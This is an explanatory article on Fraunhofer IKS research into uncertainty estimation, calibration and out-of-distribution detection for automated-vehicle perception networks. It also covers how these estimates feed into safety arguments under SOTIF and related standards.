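# Fraunhofer IKS research on uncertainty in machine-learning perception and its use in safety arguments

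## Why a perception network must report its own uncertainty

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, most often a camera image, into information about a machine's surroundings, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, a lorry ahead or a speed-limit sign. Automated cars and mobile robots rely on these networks to decide where they can safely move. All of them make mistakes, and a wrong output can look just like a correct one. Engineers therefore want the network to estimate how far each output can be trusted, so that the machine can slow down, check another sensor or stop when necessary. Research on uncertainty in perception concerns how to compute that estimate, how to check it, and how far an argument that a vehicle or machine is safe can rely on it.

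All of these questions are studied at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS, part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German non-profit organisation for applied research. According to the institute's *Engineering AI for safe systems*, it grew out of the former Fraunhofer ESK and develops dependable software for safety-critical uses in factories and vehicles. Maximilian Henne, Adrian Schwaiger, Karsten Roscher and Gereon Weiß did much of the work on the networks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020), by Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, credits an Intel research institute and the Bavarian economics ministry. The ministry's money came through the ADA Lovelace Center, which joins three Fraunhofer institutes with two Bavarian universities. Benjamin Herd and Simon Burton worked on safety arguments, and their *Addressing uncertainty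 in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) names Fraunhofer's internal ML4Safety project as its funder. Burton joined the institute's leadership in September 2020. By July 2024, the University of York's *Spotlight profile* listed Burton as York's Chair of Systems Safety, though a paper with Herd from that April still gives IKS as the affiliation of both.

Two sister institutes run separate uncertainty programmes. At Fraunhofer IAIS, Maram Akila and Joachim Sicking, who wrote the Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* (2022), study probabilistic methods for neural networks. At Fraunhofer IESE, Kläs and Sembach devised the "uncertainty wrapper", which adds uncertainty estimates to an existing model.

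### From image to score

An image classifier, the simplest kind of perception network, picks one label from a fixed list. The image enters as a grid of numbers. Layer after layer of arithmetic, with parameters that training has set, reduces the grid to a single number for each label, which engineers call a logit. A function named softmax then converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For an image x, a list of C labels and logits f₁(x) to f_C(x), the score of label i is

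y_i = exp(f_i(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_C(x))]

Suppose the list holds "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "post", and the logits for one image are 6, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 403.4, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 407.1, gives scores of 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The classifier outputs "pedestrian" with a score of 0.99.

The formula does not justify reading that score as a 99% chance that the object is a pedestrian. Halving all the logits lowers the top score to 0.88, and doubling them raises it to 0.99995, but the label stays the same. Three networks that differed only in this scale would make exactly the same mistakes on every image, and at most one of them could have scores that match the actual error rate.

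In practice the scores tend to be too high. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the score of the correct label. *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, an IKS white paper by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, attributes much of the problem to more layers, more convolutional filters (small pattern detectors that scan an image) and batch normalisation (a step that rescales values inside the network), all design choices that also made networks more capable. The paper draws on a 2017 study by Chuan Guo and colleagues.

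### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often its predictions are right. If a car's network labels 100 objects "pedestrian" with 90% confidence each, about 90 of them should be pedestrians if the network is well calibrated. If only 70 are, the network is overconfident, and if 99 are, it is underconfident.

Henne, Gansloser and colleagues require a model's confidence to match its accuracy at each level of confidence separately. *Uncertainties we can rely on*, a Fraunhofer IKS magazine article, gives a looser definition, in which a model that is 70% confident on average should be right 70% of the time. A model can meet the looser definition and still be overconfident in some of its predictions. For example, if it makes 50 predictions at 95% confidence and 50 at 45%, and 35 in each group are correct, its average confidence and its accuracy are both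 70%. Yet 30% of the predictions at 95% confidence are wrong, and those are the ones a car would act on without extra caution.

Even strict calibration describes groups of predictions, not which predictions in a group are wrong. A network that assigned 90% confidence to every image and was right nine times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help identify the errors. Akila and Sicking, at IAIS, make the related demand that the estimate be calibrated overall and also vary with the actual quality of each prediction.

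Engineers can partly correct calibration after training. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues suggested, divides all logits by one constant, as in the halving and doubling above, chosen so that the scores match the observed accuracy as closely as possible. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues acknowledge that this improves calibration significantly but do not consider it reliable, because the correction is specific to a particular dataset. On images that differ too much from the training data, the scores no longer match the accuracy.

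### Where the uncertainty comes from

A low score can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A camera on a fast-moving car may blur a figure at the roadside so that the pixels fit a pedestrian and a post equally well. More training images do not help, because the picture lacks the detail needed to tell the two apart. Some of this noise is homoscedastic (the same for every input), such as a sensor's fixed measurement error, and some is heteroscedastic (different between inputs), such as blur that changes with the car's speed. Only the heteroscedastic kind lets a machine distinguish a good frame from a bad one while it is driving.

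Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training images contain thousands of walking adults but only a handful of people in wheelchairs, many different settings of the network's parameters will fit those images about equally well. Those settings may produce different predictions for the next wheelchair user at a crossing. Standard training keeps only one setting, so these differences are lost. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about which model to choose. More or better data can reduce it, and it would fall to zero if the full distribution of the data were available.

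An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data the network was trained on. Fraunhofer IKS gives the example of a person in a costume or an unusual pose, whom an automated car might fail to identify as human. Softmax is badly suited to such cases because its scores must add up to 1 across the known labels, with no option for "none of these". A high score therefore shows that one label fits better than the others, but not that it fits well. In another example from the same article, a classifier has been trained only on images of dogs and domestic cats. Given a picture of a jaguar, it will probably return "domestic cat" with a very high score, because a jaguar looks much more like a cat than like a dog.

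A detector for out-of-distribution inputs would flag the jaguar, and perhaps the costume. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues consider such detectors promising for systems that operate in the open world, but insufficient alone, because they do not cover familiar-looking inputs that a network also gets wrong, such as the blurred pedestrian.

### The safety envelope

In 2020 Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues judged it intractable to prove that a perception network never makes a dangerous mistake, because the verification tools of the time could handle only very shallow and narrow networks and perception needs large ones. Such a proof would make reporting uncertainty much less important. Without one, they turn to an established approach in safety engineering, which leaves the AI component unproven and puts a safety envelope around it. The envelope is a monitor that switches to a verified fallback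 when it detects a problem.

The white paper by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues describes how this would work in a car with two separate paths from sensors to action. On the high-performance path, which uses machine learning, each perception stage passes on its result with an indication of how reliable it is, such as an uncertainty estimate. A supervisor, called dynamic dependability management in the white paper, combines these reports with information from additional sensors and other monitors to assess whether the machine-learning output is good enough to act on in the current situation. If it is not, the supervisor switches to the fallback path, which relies on classical methods that do not learn from data. This path offers only basic functions and has to bring the car into a safe state, for example by stopping on the hard shoulder of a motorway.

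Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues illustrate the value of an uncertainty estimate with a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a static object that needs no special protection. If the network is highly confident, the supervisor has no reason to intervene and the result may be a catastrophe. Low confidence in the same mistake can trigger the fallback, so that the car avoids the collision. Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, doesn't capture this difference because it counts each case as one error.

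The same authors state that such a supervisor is possible only if the network's self-reports, especially its uncertainty estimates, are reliable enough for safety. This is uncomfortable, because the supervisor takes part of its evidence from the component it is meant to check. Additional sensors and monitors reduce the problem but don't remove it. If they also miss the pedestrian, the supervisor won't catch the network's confident error.

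A reliable network must also avoid reporting needlessly low confidence. If it attached low confidence to everything, it would never mislead the supervisor into trusting an error, but the car would constantly pull over. The 2020 benchmark measures this trade-off between confident errors and lost performance. Burton (2022) points out in the lecture slides *Safety assurance under uncertainty* that good estimates can make a vehicle more useful, because a vehicle that can gauge the risk of its present situation need not always assume the worst case. But Burton confines the technique to uncertainty that statistics can express. When a system has no indication that its knowledge is deficient, the remedy has to come from outside the system.

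The two-path design is a concept that Henne, Gansloser and colleagues call "envisioned". They tested candidate uncertainty methods for it, mainly on image classification, which is a much smaller test than driving a car through the switch from one path to the other. The fallback also needs enough perception of its own to find the hard shoulder and reach it without hitting anyone.

### Safety arguments and the two standards

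An engineer who builds such an envelope still has to persuade other people that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The engineer usually does this with a safety argument, also called an assurance argument, which is a structured, auditable case that links evidence and explicit assumptions to the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Burton and Herd give the example of a requirement that a network locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, with a limit on how often it may miss that tolerance. Test results, analyses of the training data and assumptions about where the vehicle will drive support the claim that the network meets the requirement. An auditor can challenge any of them, or the reasoning that connects them.

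Two international standards address different causes of hazards in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a random memory chip failure or a bug in the braking software. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the function as designed has limits or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A triggering condition is a circumstance in operation that exposes such a limit and can lead to a hazard.

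An overconfident perception network is a SOTIF problem. When a car fails to brake for a person in a carnival costume, the hardware may have worked and the code may have run as written. The costume is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency lies in what the network learned. Burton illustrates this category with the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian correctly and avoid a collision. Besides the technical failure, Burton's slides list the safety driver who did not notice that the system was operating incorrectly, the company's inadequate oversight of that driver, and the lack of regulation to establish who was accountable.

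SOTIF requires developers to find as many triggering conditions as they can, so they can make those cases safe, and to keep the number of undiscovered ones low. It also requires acceptance criteria for each safety goal, which may be numerical, such as a tolerable accident rate. Burton and Herd consider the standard a good fit for machine learning, where the danger comes more from inaccuracies in the trained model than from faults in running it. Burton led the drafting of ISO PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that is based on SOTIF.

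Under this approach, a good test score alone is limited evidence that a network is safe. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) consider a network that classifies pedestrians with 99% accuracy on a benchmark, and suppose that the rest of the vehicle has measures for handling the remaining 1%. Even then, the 99% figure may be too weak a basis for a safety argument. Its strength depends on how well calibrated the network is, whether the training and test data are sound, and whether the developers understood the task and the conditions of use well enough to choose those data.

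## Estimating uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs

By 2020 researchers had proposed several alternatives to the softmax score and compared them mostly on calibration. That year, Henne and colleagues instead benchmarked five methods on the trade-off between confident errors and lost performance.

### Five ways to compute confidence

The baseline is the softmax score of the winning label. It costs nothing extra, because the network computes it anyway.

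Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, keeps it on, runs the same image through the network many times with different units switched off, and averages the softmax scores. If the network classifies a figure at the kerb as a pedestrian on some runs and as a post on others, the averaged score drops. Gal and Ghahramani argued that this approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of fixed values. The repeated runs are a burden on an embedded computer that has to keep up with a camera.

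Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell published the idea of deep ensembles in 2017. To build one, engineers train several networks of the same design on the same data and average their outputs. Each network starts from different random parameters and ends at a different solution, so their outputs can differ where the training data left the answer uncertain. The car's computer has to store and run all of the networks.

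Learned confidence, from DeVries and Taylor (2018), gives the network a second output, a number c between 0 and 1. During training, a low c buys a hint. The training procedure mixes the network's scores p with the correct answer y, which is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others:

p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

It then computes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, from the mixed scores, and adds a charge for the hint:

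L = −log(p′ of the right label) − λ·log(c)

If λ is 1 and the network gives the right label a score of only 0.2, the loss with c = 1, meaning no hint, is 1.61. With c = 0.5, the mixed score rises to 0.6 and the loss falls to 1.20, made up of 0.51 for the prediction and a penalty of 0.69 for the hint. If the score had been 0.9, the same hint would have raised the loss from 0.11 to 0.74. Training therefore lowers c on images that the network tends to get wrong. Without the penalty, the network could set c to 0 on every image and always receive the answer. In operation the network gets no hints, and c serves as the confidence estimate after a single pass.

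Evidential deep learning (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) also needs only one pass. It replaces softmax with a function that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e for each of the K labels. The total S is the sum of e + 1 over all labels. The probability of a label is (e + 1)/S, and K/S measures the overall uncertainty. With three labels and no evidence, S is 3, each label gets a third and the uncertainty is 1. With 27 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and none for the others, S is 30, "pedestrian" gets 93% and the uncertainty falls to 0.1. Unlike softmax scores, these numbers can distinguish an image with no evidence for any label from one with plenty of conflicting evidence. The method borrows from subjective logic, a calculus for reasoning with incomplete evidence.

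### Remaining error and remaining accuracy

To turn confidence into a decision, an engineer sets a threshold. Predictions above it count as certain and the machine acts on them; the rest count as uncertain and trigger the fallback. Each prediction is also right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. Here is an invented example with 1,000 images:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 900 | 60 |
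| Wrong | 5 | 35 |

The classifier gets 960 of 1,000 images right, so its accuracy is 96%. The remaining error rate (RER) is the share of all images on which the classifier is certain but wrong, here 5 images, or 0.5%. The remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the share on which it is certain and right, here 900 images, or 90%. The fallback handles the other 95 images.

Now suppose the engineer raises the threshold, and 3 of the 5 confident errors and 100 correct predictions fall below it. RER falls to 0.2% and RAR to 80%, and the fallback now handles 198 images. With the threshold at zero, no prediction counts as uncertain, so RER is 4% and RAR is 96%. Henne and colleagues plotted RAR against RER for thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.005. A better method has a higher RAR at the same RER.

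RER still doesn't account for how severe a mistake is. Confidently mistaking one kind of lorry for another counts the same as confidently mistaking a pedestrian for a post.

### The 2020 benchmark

The benchmark used three public image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (ten classes such as dog and truck) and a German traffic-sign collection with 43 classes. Henne and colleagues trained a simple 6-layer network and VGG16, a deeper standard design. They used 7 members for the ensemble and 100 passes for Monte Carlo dropout to get the best performance from each, although 5 members and 10 to 20 passes gave good results.

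Ensembles had the best trade-off on all three datasets. On MNIST, they reduced RER from 0.3% to under 0.1% with only a slight loss of RAR. On the standard test set of 10,000 digits, that is a drop from about 30 confident errors to fewer than 10. Henne and colleagues caution that differences this small may be due to chance in training. Dropout could lower RER further, but this reduced accuracy by almost 4%.

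CIFAR-10 was much harder. RER could fall from almost 12% to 2%, but only if RAR fell to 75%. The remaining 23% of images would go to the fallback, a large share for a car that needs to keep moving. Learned confidence performed well here, ranking second, and evidential learning almost matched dropout.

On traffic signs, learned confidence, dropout and plain softmax performed similarly, though softmax could not reach error rates as low as the other methods. Henne and colleagues had not expected softmax to do so well and attributed this to the small network. On CIFAR-10, VGG16's softmax scores were significantly worse calibrated than the smaller network's and much less useful for reducing RER.

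The methods also differed in the range of confidence values they assigned. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble, dropout and softmax almost never assigned very low confidence, even to wrong answers, and their most useful thresholds were around 0.8. The ensemble was the best calibrated of all the methods. Learned confidence and evidential learning covered the whole range, giving low confidence to most errors and also to some correct predictions. This makes them poorly calibrated but gives the engineer a wide choice of workable thresholds.

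Evidential learning did not perform reasonably on traffic signs with either network, so Henne and colleagues left it out for that dataset. Dropout with VGG16 produced almost no variation between passes on any of the datasets, even after they added more dropout layers. They suspected that the large network had learned redundant ways to reach the same answer. Learned confidence worked considerably better with VGG16, so they used VGG16 for that method and mostly the 6-layer network for the rest. The second place of learned confidence on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to the network.

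These rankings come from tests of small classifiers in 2020, and at least one later test had a different result. In netidee's *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detection*, an undated blog post from a small project, plain confidence was faster than ensembles, dropout and a variant of evidential learning, and better at estimating an object detector's uncertainty on images that differed from its training data. One small project doesn't overturn the benchmark, but its result is a reason not to assume that an ensemble is the best choice for a new task.

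### Why uncertainty misses unfamiliar inputs

The 2020 benchmark drew its test images from the same collections as its training images. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Adrian Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2020) instead tested several uncertainty methods on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, for which confidence should always be low. The methods detected some of the unfamiliar images with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but the researchers concluded that the methods are not sufficient alone for reliable detection.

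Ulmer and Cinà (2020) offer a mathematical explanation in *Know Your Limits*. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits follow a linear formula, f(x) = Vx + a. If one feature of any input keeps increasing, the input eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there. Each logit then changes linearly, and the gaps between the logits usually keep growing.

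Suppose the logits in that region are 0.5x for "cat" and 0.2x + 1 for "dog". At x = 10 they are 5 and 3, and softmax gives "cat" a score of 0.88. At x = 100 they are 50 and 21, and the score differs from 1 by less than a trillionth. The score levels off near 1 as the input moves further from the training data, although a good detector's confidence should fall.

Ulmer and Cinà prove that ensembles and variational methods such as Monte Carlo dropout have the same problem. As an input moves away from the training data without limit, each member's prediction approaches a fixed value, and so does the disagreement between members. The result holds for several common measures of uncertainty, including one meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. The proof assumes that every feature influences every logit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so for camera images the theorem explains a tendency but does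 not prove that detection must fail. The paper illustrates the result with synthetic data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic objection that uncertainty-based detectors treat high uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. A model can be uncertain about a blurred pedestrian, although pedestrians are familiar to it, and can confidently label an unfamiliar jaguar "domestic cat". On this view, bigger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't solve the problem, because none of them makes uncertainty a measure of unfamiliarity. The paper also faults detectors that measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, since that distance doesn't always indicate whether the input is unfamiliar.

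### Object detectors

A car must locate objects as well as identify them. An object detector draws a box around each object and attaches a label and a confidence score. It usually produces many overlapping boxes for one object, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it too much.

Franziska Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021) found in *From Black-box to White-box* that suppressing duplicate boxes can spoil calibration. Suppose a detector places ten boxes on one pedestrian and two stray boxes on empty road, all with 80% confidence. Ten of the twelve boxes are right, so 80% is roughly accurate. Suppression leaves one correct box and both strays, so only a third of the remaining boxes are right, but their confidence is still 80%.

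The team tested two standard detectors on people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They counted a box as right if it had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.6 with a real person's box. IoU is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The team sorted the boxes into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and the share of boxes that were right, weighting each bin by the number of boxes in it. For Faster R-CNN, the average gap grew from 4.6% before suppression, which deletes overlapping boxes, to 9.4% after it. For RetinaNet, whose training method makes it underconfident, the gap fell from 23.1% to 20.9%. When the team corrected the scores before suppression, both detectors became overconfident afterwards. The team left open how to build the correction into a working detector, and suggested trying methods that merge overlapping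 boxes instead of deleting them.

A missed pedestrian is harder to catch because there is no box, and so no confidence score to check. In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023), Franziska Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues added a detector for eight body parts, such as heads, hands and feet. If this detector finds a hand that does not sufficiently overlap any detected person, a monitor warns that the main detector may have missed someone. If it finds no body parts on a detected person, the monitor warns of a false detection. For comparison, they also built a monitor that used a second ordinary person detector.

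YOLOX, one of the three detector designs tested, missed at least one person in 3,221 of 11,691 COCO images. The second person detector raised a correct alarm for 646 of these and the body-part detector for 1,283, with 110 and 228 false alarms respectively. Training one network on people and parts together worked better, and across the three designs its monitor flagged 45% to 52% of the COCO images with a missed person. The abstract mentions a reduction in missed people by "factors of up to 9", but the ninefold figure in the results is the ratio of the monitor's net benefit (missed people found, minus body parts detected where there was no person) to the comparison monitor's. The monitors were poor at spotting false detections, although joint training cut the number of images containing them by up to half.

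The body-part monitor looks for people, a class the network has learned to recognise. To find objects of unknown kinds, Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, built a system called PROWL on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model already trained on 142 million images. An engineer lists the classes that belong to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the machine is meant to operate, and supplies a few examples of each. PROWL averages DINOv2's features over each example to obtain prototypes. It then compares every part of a new image with all the prototypes and marks pixels that resemble none of them closely enough. Finally, a separate model, CutLER, outlines whole objects, and an object counts as unknown if most of its pixels are marked. The whole process requires no training on road images.

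The system performed poorly without the outlines. On RoadObstacle, a set of photographs of small obstacles on the road, the IoU between the marked pixels and the real obstacles was 7% without the outlines and 49% with them. On rail images into which the researchers had painted foreign objects, it rose from 8% to 83%. The rail setup listed only six known classes, which did not include vegetation or buildings, so without the outlines the system marked those as unknown too.

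Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report that PROWL beats supervised methods on RoadObstacle if those methods trained without examples of unknown objects. That comparison is limited because it includes only one such method, Maskomaly, which did very badly on those images despite a good record on the official benchmark. The researchers ran Maskomaly themselves because most other methods had no published results on those images. PROWL also relies on distance between features, so the 2025 objection to feature-based detectors applies to it. In a 2025 follow-up, Sinhamahapatra, Bose and colleagues use open-vocabulary detection, which can work with object names that were not on a fixed training list, and report strong results on the same two road benchmarks.

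*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026), which is not an IKS paper, reports that widely used benchmarks for object detectors have fundamental flaws that affect up to 13% of the objects in the OOD test data. It also describes the gains from better scoring functions and thresholds as only incremental, and calls for changes across the whole development process.

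### Robuscope

IKS has turned its metrics for classifiers into a standalone online tool. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Robuscope* page, the user uploads a JSON file of a model's results, not the model or the original images. There is no minimum amount of data, but the institute recommends at least 30 data points per class. The tool returns an interactive report with explanations and advice on uncertainty methods.

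Fraunhofer IKS's *Results of the Robustness Evaluation* is a sample report for a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 83.3% of images. With a confidence threshold of about 65%, the classifier's RER falls from 16.7% to 8.3% and its RAR is 75.9%. The 2020 benchmark reached an RER of 2% on CIFAR-10 at almost the same RAR. Eliminating confident errors would require rejecting every prediction below 100% confidence, which would leave about 12% of the images.

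The overall averages hide problems with particular classes. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 4 percentage points overall, but 11 for cats and 1 for trucks. The classifier labels 16.8% of cats as dogs, with an average confidence of 68%. When it mistakes a dog for a ship, its confidence averages 90.7%. The report also covers prediction stability, the difference in confidence between the two most likely labels. This difference exceeds 80 percentage points for 17% of the wrong predictions, so in those cases the classifier was not close to choosing another label.

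The sample includes a test with unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes. The classifier scores 0.84, which means it gives a randomly chosen familiar image higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one about 84% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

Since Robuscope receives only predictions, it cannot check whether the test images resemble the places where the machine will work, whether the labels are correct, or whether the user left out difficult cases. The sample report advises using the confidence scores only where the data in operation resemble the test data. Thirty data points per class is also very little evidence for a safety claim, because a classifier that gets all 30 right could still have a true error rate of nearly 10% on that class, at the 95% confidence level.

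## Finding the doubts in a safety argument

A test result, such as a remaining error rate, is evidence of safety only if an argument connects it to what will happen on the road. That argument may have gaps even if the test was sound. Burton and Herd use the term assurance uncertainty for doubt about whether a safety argument is complete and valid, and *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* sets out a way to locate it. A network's uncertainty estimates cannot cover this doubt, because it concerns the developers' reasoning, not any particular image.

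### The safety contract

The method starts from a contract that Burton and colleagues formulated in 2019. Assumptions A describe the conditions in which the model has to work, such as the types of object on the road and the quality of the camera signal. Guarantees G describe what its output must achieve, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. For every input i in the set I of possible inputs, the model M must satisfy

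A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The arrow means "implies". If the assumptions include a clean lens, an image from a mud-covered camera cannot break the contract, and another part of the vehicle has to deal with the mud.

The guarantees need more detail than a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road", an example from Burton (2022), *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Developers have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the network must detect one, and how many consecutive errors the vehicle can tolerate.

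No realistic perception network meets its guarantees on every input, so Burton and Herd turn the contract into a probability. If P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain (ODD), the model is acceptably safe when

[sum of P(i) over inputs that meet A and G] / [sum of P(i) over inputs that meet A] ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, here the lowest tolerable probability that the model meets its guarantees. The weighting makes a failure count for more in a common situation than in a rare one. The formula does not account for how much harm a failure does, so errors of different severity need separate guarantees and criteria.

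### The gap between the test and the road

Nobody knows P(i) for every situation on a public road. Developers instead run the model on a finite set of samples and estimate its failure rate:

λ = (samples that meet A but not G) / (samples that meet A)

They then check whether 1 − λ is at least AC. The check treats every sample as equally likely, which may not be true on the road.

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 0.1% of images in clear weather and 2% in rain. If 1% of the test images show rain, the estimated failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2%, or about 0.12%. On a road where it rains 5% of the time, the rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.20%. If the acceptance criterion is 99.85%, which allows a failure rate of 0.15%, the detector passes the test but is not acceptably safe on that road. A larger test set with the same mix of weather would make the estimate more precise,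 but the estimate would still be too low for that road.

Developers who know how often it rains can reweight their test results to match. But if only 100 of 10,000 test images show rain and the detector fails on 2 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate in rain runs from 0.2% to 7%. Developers also can't reweight for a condition that nobody recorded, such as low sun on a wet road.

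Tests also often cannot measure the guarantees directly, so developers measure properties that they expect to matter, such as recall (the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds) or robustness to noise. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 30 of 3,000 video frames. Its recall is 99% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. If they are scattered, software that tracks objects from frame to frame can probably fill them in, but if they are consecutive, at 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres without detecting the pedestrian.

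Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the estimated and the actual failure rate. In his 2023 slides on the article, Burton says that some gap is inevitable for any non-trivial system, and that conservative assurance or safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle should compensate for it.

### Sources and levels of doubt

The article traces assurance uncertainty to the input space and task, the data, and the model.

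The input space and the task may be too complex to describe fully. Developers use machine learning partly because nobody can write rules for recognising every pedestrian, yet a safety argument needs a description of the pedestrians the network must recognise. Burton's slides call this the specification paradox. The data may leave out important situations or contain wrong labels, and test images from the same source as the training images are likely to leave out the same situations. A large network may also respond differently to two nearly identical images, and its developers often cannot tell why.

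Burton and Herd grade these doubts using four levels from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples in the table continue the invented case of the detector in rain.

| Level | What is in doubt | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | How chance events will turn out | A raindrop on the lens hides one pedestrian but not the next |
| 2 | The probability estimated from the evidence | Two failures in 100 images fit a true rate of 0.2% to 7% |
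| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete enough | All 100 images come from summer showers in one city |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands how the situation works | Reflections on the road, and not the rain, may cause the failures |

Statistics such as variance and confidence intervals can describe the first two levels. At level 3, subjective probabilities may still be useful. At level 4, developers can no longer produce reliable numbers and largely depend on qualitative judgement.

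A separate scale, from Bradley and Drechsler (2014), describes how severe the uncertainty is at each level. Certainty is full knowledge of the system. Mild uncertainty leaves enough information for a precise judgement, such as a well-founded probability. Severe uncertainty leaves only enough for a partial or imprecise judgement. Ignorance means having too little information for any judgement.

Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions have only mild uncertainty at all four levels. This standard is demanding, and it's hard to see how to apply it at level 4, because mild uncertainty allows precise judgements and reliable numbers are no longer available at that level.

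### Questioning each step

The article applies these scales to a sample argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram in which claims branch into narrower claims and end in evidence. The top claim, G1, is that the model fulfils its contract. Five others support it:

- G2: the safety requirements for the model are complete and consistent.
- G3: the training and test data are good enough.
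- G4: the chosen technology and design can meet the requirements, with the help of measures such as uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.
- G5: tests show that the trained model performs well enough.
- G6: the developers and operators can deal with problems that emerge in operation.

Burton and Herd use a 2011 method by Richard Hawkins and colleagues to mark the assertions in a safety argument that themselves need support. Some assertions concern context, for example that the pedestrians on a route fit the definition in the requirements. Others concern evidence, for example that the labels on the test images are correct. Still others, called asserted inferences, link supporting claims to a conclusion, for example that a detector with high recall and good robustness will prevent collisions. Developers have to justify each assertion, identify the remaining doubts and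 show that these are too small to matter.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs, as evidence

Burton and Herd use the example of a pedestrian-recognition network with an OOD detector. The detector supports part of G4, the claim that the surrounding system can sufficiently limit the effects of the network's remaining errors. Experiments have already shown that such detectors miss many unfamiliar images. Burton and Herd also raise the problem of how to establish that a detector makes the vehicle safer.

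The context is in doubt because the argument assumes that unfamiliar inputs will occur in operation and affect safety. To check this, developers need to know which inputs are familiar, which requires a definition of a pedestrian. It is unclear whether that definition should include a person in a carnival costume or someone half inside a car boot. Developers can only describe the range of pedestrians in words and examples, so Burton and Herd grade the uncertainty as severe, with possible ignorance at level 4. They suggest requiring the network to detect all obstacles, human or not, restricting where the vehicle may drive, and collecting more observations in operation. Detecting all obstacles removes the need to define a pedestrian, but it also removes information the car could use, because a pedestrian at the kerb, unlike a post, may step into the road.

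The evidence for the detector's effectiveness is also weak. An experiment can measure how well a detector picks out unfamiliar images from a collection such as CIFAR-100, but the result is little evidence of how well it would pick out costumes on a road. Real unfamiliar inputs are rare and hard to define, and developers may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar input or some other weakness of the network caused a failure. Burton and Herd therefore see the main doubts at levels 3 and 4, and propose dedicated tests that include synthetic and altered images. They also warn that such images may not match the real environment closely enough and may miss triggering conditions, so the tests would help but would need their own supporting argument.

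Finally, how much safer a good detector makes a vehicle depends on how many failures unfamiliar inputs cause. Suppose a network fails on 200 of 100,000 images, and a detector catches 90% of the failures due to unfamiliar inputs. If there are 10 such failures, the detector catches 9 and the failure rate falls from 0.200% to 0.191%. If there are 100, it catches 90 and the rate falls to 0.110%. The detector is equally good in both cases, but only the second result would meet the 0.15% limit in the earlier example. Burton and Herd consider the uncertainty about what causes failures severe. To reduce it, they propose a systematic safety analysis, with experiments to measure how often unfamiliar inputs occur on the road and how often they lead to errors.

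### When a convincing argument is possible

Burton and Herd conclude that developers may eventually make a convincing argument for a model they understand well, even if its environment and task are highly uncertain. Developers may also succeed with a network they do not understand, if the task is well defined and fairly simple. If the environment, task and model are all highly uncertain, Burton and Herd consider a convincing argument "not conceivable" with the methods of 2023.

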